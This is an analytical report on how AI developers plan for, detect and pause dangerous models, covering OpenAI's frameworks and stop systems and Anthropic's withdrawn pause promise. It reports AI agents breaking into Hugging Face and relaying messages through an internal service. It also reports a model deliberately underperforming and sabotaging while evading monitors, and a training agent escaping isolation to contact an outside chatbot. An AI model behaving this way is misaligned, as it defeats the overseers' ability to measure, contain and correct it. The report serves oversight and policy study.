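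Constantin reports that, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do, so cost doesn't seem to have been the reason. That underestimate fits the view that planners misjudge the odds. The warning in May fits the organizational explanation better, since one group at OpenAI had information that another group needed, as at TEPCO. But OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone tried to hide the warning.

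### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the company's first at that level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework permits this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot to judgment. The company had to consider both criminal use of the model and harmful actions the model might take on its own.

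To test for misuse, OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are not enough on their own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added automated filters, made the model more cautious with suspicious accounts, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

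The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and put tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior. OpenAI added monitoring that could stop the model when customers let it use tools.

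OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in this case. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary text, and saw these evasions mostly when it asked for them.

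Astra therefore seems to have been better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to check. Its ability to do badly on purpose is especially worrying for safety frameworks, because a model that did this on a capability test could score below a threshold that its real abilities exceed.

### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI can make a good case that its safety framework kept up. The company had written down what would count as Critical, it acted the day after an uncertain result, and it accepted a costly delay. By its own measures, the model it eventually released was safer than the previous one in most respects. TEPCO's managers had a much more specific warning but spent almost three years waiting for a better one.

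One argument against the framework is that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack, and called the pause a response to what the attack had exposed. Nobody knows how much the company would have slowed down if Astra's test results had been the only bad news. It might have faced its first Critical model with the same weak test environments and patchy monitoring it had in early July.

The framework also did nothing to stop the model that led the attack. It requires safeguards during development only for a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had not given this model that rating when the model broke into another company's systems. For a model rated High, the framework mainly restricts release, which did not help with a model OpenAI never meant to release.

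Even the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards was never fully tested. Through most of August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it had the safeguards. This order is consistent with either caution or a desire to avoid a complete halt.

On balance, the framework worked reasonably well for models being prepared for release and badly for models under test. OpenAI largely conceded this when it said it needed "a broader approach" than the framework. It had assumed away the possibility that a model would do serious damage during testing, before anyone had rated it dangerous. OpenAI could have foreseen this, since the framework already required protection during development for Critical models.

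### Jumps in biology

OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face attack because the damage was limited and repairable. An epidemic would not allow developers to learn afterwards, so tests for biological weapons risk need to detect the danger in advance. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capabilities before it happened.

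Suppose a developer sounds an alarm when a model scores 80 on some test and considers a model dangerous at 100. If each new model gains 5 points, the alarm sounds about four models before a dangerous one. If one new model gains 25 points, the score can jump from 79 to 104, and the alarm sounds only once the model is dangerous.

A better test may not solve this, because quick tests have a maximum score that strong models can reach, and realistic trials take too long. Astra scored 100% on one public hacking benchmark, so its score could not show how much further its abilities went. When the results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index had already risen from about 148 to 156.

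A late warning doesn't have to be a disaster if the developer tests a model before using it widely and then stops for as long as the safeguards take to build. OpenAI needed nearly six weeks to restart its largest run, and some of its smaller experiments were still on hold after that. Safeguards against a new kind of biological weapon might take far longer, particularly if they depended on laboratories and governments as well as the developer.

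### What would settle the dispute

Developers could test their assumption of gradual progress by publishing forecasts before each large training run. For every dangerous ability they track, they would give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the new model's score. Out of 20 forecasts, about two should miss. Six or more misses would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would be good evidence that abilities were jumping in ways the developer could not predict.

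They could also publish three dates for each safeguard: when a test first indicated it was needed, when it was ready, and when the company first used a model that needed it. If safeguards were usually ready before the models were used, the framework would be keeping up. In July, OpenAI used a model in cybersecurity tests before the monitoring for those tests was ready.

The most useful evidence may come from the model that led the attack, which OpenAI still has in encrypted storage. OpenAI said in July that its Safety Advisory Group and board committee would review the case under the framework. It could run the Critical tests on that model and publish the results. If the model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had been training and testing a Critical model for weeks without knowing it. If it did not, the threshold is too high to cover a model that can break into a real company. If a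 single agent fell short but a group of them reached the threshold, developers would need to start testing their models in groups.

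## Whether a company would carry out a costly contingency plan

Even a timely warning from testing can achieve nothing if a developer's leaders decide they would lose too much by acting on it. In 2023, the Swiss authorities had a usable plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a sale instead. An AI company that followed a plan to slow down might give up billions of dollars and lose its lead to a rival.

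Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions and withdrew the promise in 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as the company's models became more capable. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build models faster than it could protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

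The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival had crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and these results were unlikely to persuade governments or other companies to act. Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

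Anthropic's last reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards later models would need. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest standard of security, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the promise's purpose.

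This last reason is awkward for the company, because a promise to pause matters most when the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time its models reached the higher levels. Its plan depended on that assumption, and when the assumption began to fail, the company gave up the pause that would have protected against the failure. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone might put a less careful company in front. That is a serious argument, but it applied just as much in 2023.

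### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model now depends on what it knows about its rivals. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it would make a significant effort to match the competitor but would not necessarily delay.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
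| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival with a comparable model has weak safeguards | No delay |
| It cannot tell which of these is true | No delay |

The last two rows are the most likely. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual, and according to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

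OpenAI may also relax its safeguards after a rival's unprotected release, but only once it has confirmed that release. Anthropic may continue until it has strong evidence about its rivals, so OpenAI's policy, as written, is stricter when the evidence is unclear. But each company judges for itself whether the condition is met, and each can rewrite its policy.

### Whether staff had called it binding

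Some people outside Anthropic had treated the 2023 policy as a firm promise, and they say Anthropic employees encouraged them to. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him.

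Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favorable the politics would be by 2026. He thinks the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can now check more of what the company does.

Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz broadly agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before the promise became inconvenient.

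The policy's 2023 wording supports the critics, since "commit" is a strong word and the policy attached it to a stated condition. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the document, so anyone who relied on the promise was trusting the company's leaders not to use that right. Mowshowitz has offered a fair test of those leaders, promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

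### What the company owes

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay much of that no matter how little it uses. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

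In June, customers' contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or about 2% of what it had committed to spend on cloud computing. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its cloud commitments.

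Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor could reasonably conclude that the company may one day need to slow down.

Anthropic's prospectus gives little sign that the company would carry out such a plan alone. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Research & Development World reports that in June, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic had written that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt the most advanced AI development.

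Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. The law also requires the company to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A small group of people would therefore be free to slow the company down, though several of them would lose a lot of money by doing so.

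### The cost of a three-month delay

Published figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, or about $4.9 billion every three months. A three-month delay would waste that much if all the computing capacity sat idle, but the company could use much of it for safety research or to serve customers.

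Lost growth would probably cost more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Suppose a three-month delay freezes revenue for one quarter, after which it grows as it would have. The table shows revenue over the next four quarters, in billions of dollars.

| Growth per quarter | Without the delay | With the delay | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 78 | 8 |
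| 20% | 108 | 90 | 18 |
| 45% | 185 | 128 | 57 |

In the middle row, the company loses $18 billion of revenue. Serving customers cost it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, so losing that revenue would leave it about $15 billion worse off. Adding the idle computing brings the cost to about $20 billion. This estimate is too high if existing models keep winning customers during the delay, and too low if customers leave for a rival and don't come back.

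Anthropic could pay $20 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares, according to Mowshowitz. A long pause would be much more dangerous because of the computing contracts. If the company had to pay $750 billion in equal installments over five years, it would owe $37.5 billion a quarter. With quarterly revenue stuck at $16.8 billion, it would use up the $131 billion in about a year and a half, even if it paid no staff. The real payments probably start lower and rise later, and the company might be able to resell some of the capacity. But a developer that signs such contracts makes slowing down more expensive before it knows whether it will need to.

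The company also has less reason to delay than everyone else. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion and cost the world $20 trillion. By the rule that preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, a $20 billion delay is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. For the world, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 0.1 points. A well-run company that cared only about its own value would therefore refuse a delay that lowered the chance by 1 point, even though the world would be better off with it.

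### Pacing as the proposed answer

Amodei's answer to this problem is for every developer to slow down together. Amodei set out a plan on 12 September 2026 with three steps, which countries and companies could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
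2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this might break competition law, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

The first step matters because nobody can enforce a slowdown without being able to check that it is happening. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Supervisors did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, so having people inside helps only if someone has to act on what they find.

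*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's main competitors endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three specified a pace. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

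For the third step, Amodei listed possible agreements with China in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He argued that neither side would lose much strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

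In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Companies would have to use outside evaluators. A waiting period would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm.

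### Objections to pacing

The most common objection in Washington is that China would catch up. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has made this argument, as did David Sacks, a former Trump official, on the day of Amodei's first essay. Amodei largely accepts the premise. He wrote that Chinese projects would overtake American companies if they slowed down by more than their lead, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A three-month delay across the American industry would use up between a quarter and half of that lead.

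But this objection applies only to a delay by the whole industry. If Anthropic alone waits three months while OpenAI and Google continue, it may lose its position, but America's lead stays about the same. Sacks seemed to see this, because he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their favor.

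Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why anyone would let the industry police itself. He welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares. Amodei has since conceded much of this, writing that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

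Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they go far enough. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to competitors that want to attract the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz thinks even the best practices in that race are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that by staying in front Anthropic encourages others to build it faster.

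In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question the emphasis on developers. They think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capabilities, and that the most neglected defense is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when safeguards fail. This is a useful correction because better-protected computer networks or faster detection of epidemics would help even if no company kept a promise to pause. But resilience does less to address the loss of control that Hubinger and Pachocki fear, and it takes time to build, which pacing is supposed to provide.

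### What the law can compel

European law comes closest to forcing a developer to hold back. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, far less than the $20 billion that a three-month delay might cost. Losing access to European customers would be a stronger threat.

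Under the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a developer should proceed with a model only if the developer has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgment first, although the Commission can question it. It is also unclear how far the law applies inside a company's own laboratory. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research covers internal testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

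California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation can make a company keep to its framework. The law does not specify what the framework must contain, and a company can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate compliance document, so it could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

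None of the three major proposals before Congress had become law by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
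| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do unintentionally to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government impose pacing directly, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The bill may never become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told *Newsweek* that the Trump administration would veto any regulation and that Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override it.

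For the next year or two, then, whether a leading American developer slows down will depend mostly on its own leaders.

### Slowdowns that companies have carried out

Those leaders have made some sacrifices. OpenAI held back its largest training run for much of August 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January.

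Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

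The delay went further than the prospectus had suggested five weeks earlier, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it suggests that fear of shareholders is a poor excuse for refusing a short delay.

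The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. In November, the research group METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, so progress has not stopped.

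Anthropic has also accepted a loss unrelated to slowing down. In February 2026, it refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz takes some hope from that refusal, and he has more faith in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

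The record so far supports him. Anthropic withdrew its written promise to pause, but its leaders later chose a delay that no policy required. Both companies' slowdowns lasted only weeks, and both kept selling their existing models. They also had something to gain, since OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and legislators were threatening tougher rules. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer give up a quarter's growth, or let a rival overtake it, because its alignment research was not ready.

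Anthropic may face a similar choice in January. Amodei has not published a measurable standard for starting the training run, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company finished the safety work or decided it had waited long enough.

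## What a contingency plan for an AI developer would contain

Anthropic could have prepared for its January decision by writing down which results would justify starting the training run and which would justify waiting longer. Any developer can do this using assumption-based planning, a method RAND devised for the US Army.

Consider an invented company that trains a large model every six months and plans to start the next one in 26 weeks. Its strategy assumes that alignment methods will be ready before the next large model needs them, and that each model will be only moderately more capable than the last. Both assumptions are load-bearing, because the company would have to change its scaling plan if either failed. Both are also vulnerable. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of truthfulness, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated their model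 Critical.

### A worked example

| | Alignment methods are late | A model is far more capable than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Twelve weeks before training starts, testers find fewer than 36 of 40 faults that another team has hidden in copies of the current model | During training, the model scores above the forecast ceiling for any of five dangerous abilities |
| Who decides | The head of safety announces the result, and the hold begins automatically | The officer on duty can stop the run alone |
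| Action | Postpone the run and give its computing power to alignment research, while still selling existing models | Stop the run, cut the model off from tools and networks, and test it alone and in groups |
| Reserves | $12 billion in cash, a right to postpone some computing deliveries, and 150 engineers trained to switch to alignment work | An isolated place to test the model, spare computing power for monitoring, and outside testers under contract |
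| Condition for resuming | Testers find at least 36 of 40 new faults, twice in a row | Safeguards for the measured ability work in a trial, and the company issues a new forecast |

The hidden faults might include a habit of lying about failed work. The pass mark of 36 allows for some bad luck. A company whose methods really find 95% of such faults would still fail the test about 5% of the time, while one whose methods find only 80% would fail about 92% of the time. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

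For the second trigger, the company sets a ceiling for each ability at a score it is 99% sure the model will stay under. With five abilities, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% per run if the forecasts are sound. If the company were only 95% sure of each ceiling, the chance could be as high as 25%, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The company tests the model repeatedly during training, because testing only the finished model could reveal a jump only after it had happened.

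The company has to make some preparations before any trigger occurs. If the safeguards for the next capability threshold take 20 weeks to build and a jump in capability could come without notice, the company has to build them before it starts the training run. Another hedging action is securing the right to postpone computing deliveries, which the company has to negotiate when it signs the contract, since a supplier has little reason to grant it later. The company can also make its assumptions more likely to hold by enlarging its training runs in smaller steps and assigning its AI researchers to alignment first.

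The plan lets one person stop a run, but restarting it requires approval from both the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Restarting has the stricter rule because a mistaken restart may be impossible to undo, whereas the developer might lose a few days of work to a mistaken stop.

The cash would cover a hold of about three months. If the testers were still missing too many faults by then, the company would have to decide whether to keep waiting alone or try to get its rivals to stop training too. The plan should set the date for that decision and keep the hold in place until the board makes it. Otherwise training might restart only because the money was running out.

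### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines divide authority in a similar way. They center on the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI wants one for each frontier reinforcement learning run, covering the model's training, isolation and monitoring.

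The procedure that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* has several features that would have helped at TEPCO. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. TEPCO's tsunami specialists could hardly get a meeting with senior managers. A compulsory dissent report would have put the specialists' objections in front of those managers in writing.

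The guidelines also contain two triggers for pausing training. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing all the affected training. The leader in charge of the run answers in performance reviews for the safety case and any incident, so at least one ambitious person has a reason to care about both.

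The guidelines are weaker on how much evidence is enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Without an agreed standard, each case depends on the judgment of reviewers who also want the company to succeed.

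Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply safety cases to advanced AI. Safety engineers first define the boundary of the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under stated conditions. That boundary can be hard to draw. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents passed messages through an internal service that OpenAI used for fetching software, so a safety case that drew its boundary around each agent would have missed the danger. A training run also changes the model while the argument is supposed to hold. These are good reasons to distrust a finished safety case, but the vetoes and automatic pauses are useful even when the argument is poor.

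### How quickly a developer can stop

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. The most detailed press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to customers, with a safety review between stages.

During research, OpenAI does not assume that alignment has worked. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models off the internet and monitors everything they do. These precautions offer real protection if the first assumption fails. The protection weakens once staff start using the model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI tests alignment before allowing this, and relies on it much more afterward.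 The company therefore still needs alignment methods to be ready, though somewhat later than the start of training.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September tested the company's arrangements for stopping a training run. An agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

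The automated part of the response worked well. But under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert had that priority, staff took five times as long as the rule allows.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. The speed matters because OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. A group that size does 25,000 agent-hours of work in 2.5 hours, but fewer than 100 in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so a faster system does little to make up for a slow decision.

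In August, Anthropic's public response to OpenAI's pause was less reassuring. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that may make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Prevention is better than an emergency stop, but a developer needs a contingency plan in case its guardrails fail. Anthropic's argument resembles Letwin's remark that the national security strategy did not cover leaving the EU because the government intended to stay. Amodei later acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and the company delayed its next training run, which shows that it can hold back without an emergency.

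### Thresholds that every developer would share

A company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, so OpenAI wants developers to agree on the points at which all of them must prove their safeguards. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane also wrote that if the company could not meet certain safety standards without slowing down, it should put safety first. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

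On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published a post proposing a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model.

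To help decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, so it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has decided to publish how its scores have changed over time, so developers have a common measure of progress.

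Perplexity is an attractive trigger because it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to the abilities that worry people most. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and a developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could shift its effort to that stage of training. The other tests would have to catch abilities gained this way.

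The proposal did not specify the first limit or what a developer would have to show to pass the monitoring check. Two companies could therefore look at the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the limit, so the proposal does not yet contain a trigger in the sense used here. Specifying both would strengthen the proposal more than another general endorsement of pacing.

### What evaluators inside a company can do

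Outside evaluators could make the triggers in the worked example much harder to manipulate. They could plant the hidden faults themselves and keep sealed copies of the company's forecasts until the results came in. A company worried about revealing its plans to rivals would then not have to publish a forecast before the run.

Developers have taken some steps in this direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that in early safety frameworks, developers stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, each published an investigation. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases require that auditors have enough access to check a case's contents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving evaluators internal access.

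Investigating an attack afterward is easier than judging a training run that has not started. To influence a decision about a run, evaluators need to see the evidence before the decision is made. Anthropic gives reviewers of its risk reports 30 days, which would be far too long for confirming a trigger in the middle of a run, but an evaluator embedded in the company could confirm it within hours.

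Evaluators still have no authority over the decision itself. Requiring an evaluator's signature before a run resumes would be a modest improvement, and the company would remain free to stop a run at any time.

### Rehearsing a disaster and rehearsing a halt

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

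The planning is mostly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but would find it difficult, because the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. The companies are mainly preparing by educating members of Congress, to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

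Preparing for the political aftermath is reasonable, and better-informed legislators might write better laws, but this work begins after people have been hurt. It does not test whether the company could have stopped the model that did the damage, or whether its leaders would have agreed to stop it in time. OpenAI's description could include rehearsing a halt, but nothing in Curi's reporting suggests that it does.

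OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework provided for "safety drills" to test how the company's culture would stand up to an emergency, according to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

A drill for a halt could be simple. On a day that few people know in advance, someone sends a realistic alert about an ordinary training run. Observers time how long the staff take to notice the alert, decide what to do and stop the run, then check whether any copies of the model are still running. Afterward the staff practice restarting. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for future models cost about $2.2 million an hour in the first half of 2026. Four drills a year that each stopped all of that work for an hour would waste about $9 million, plus the cost of restarting.

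In a second kind of drill, the executives would meet with the finance director, receive bad results from the hidden-fault test, and have to decide which computing deliveries to postpone and what to tell customers. This would test the expensive part of the plan, which no technical drill can cover.

### Which preparations exist only on paper

A contingency plan is more than a document if the developer has rehearsed it, set aside money for it, put someone in charge of it and let outsiders check it. Developers meet these criteria much better for short pauses than for long ones.

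| Response | Drilled | Funded | Assigned | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a misbehaving run | OpenAI did it for real in September, after 2.5 hours | Yes, including the monitoring | Safety, security and research staff on call | METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack |
| Holding a large run for weeks | OpenAI did it in August, and Anthropic is doing it now | Companies have absorbed the cost as it arose | Senior leaders | Evaluators can comment, but the company decides |
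| Giving up a quarter's growth because alignment is behind | Never | No reserve announced | Company leaders, without a fixed trigger | Little for them to check |

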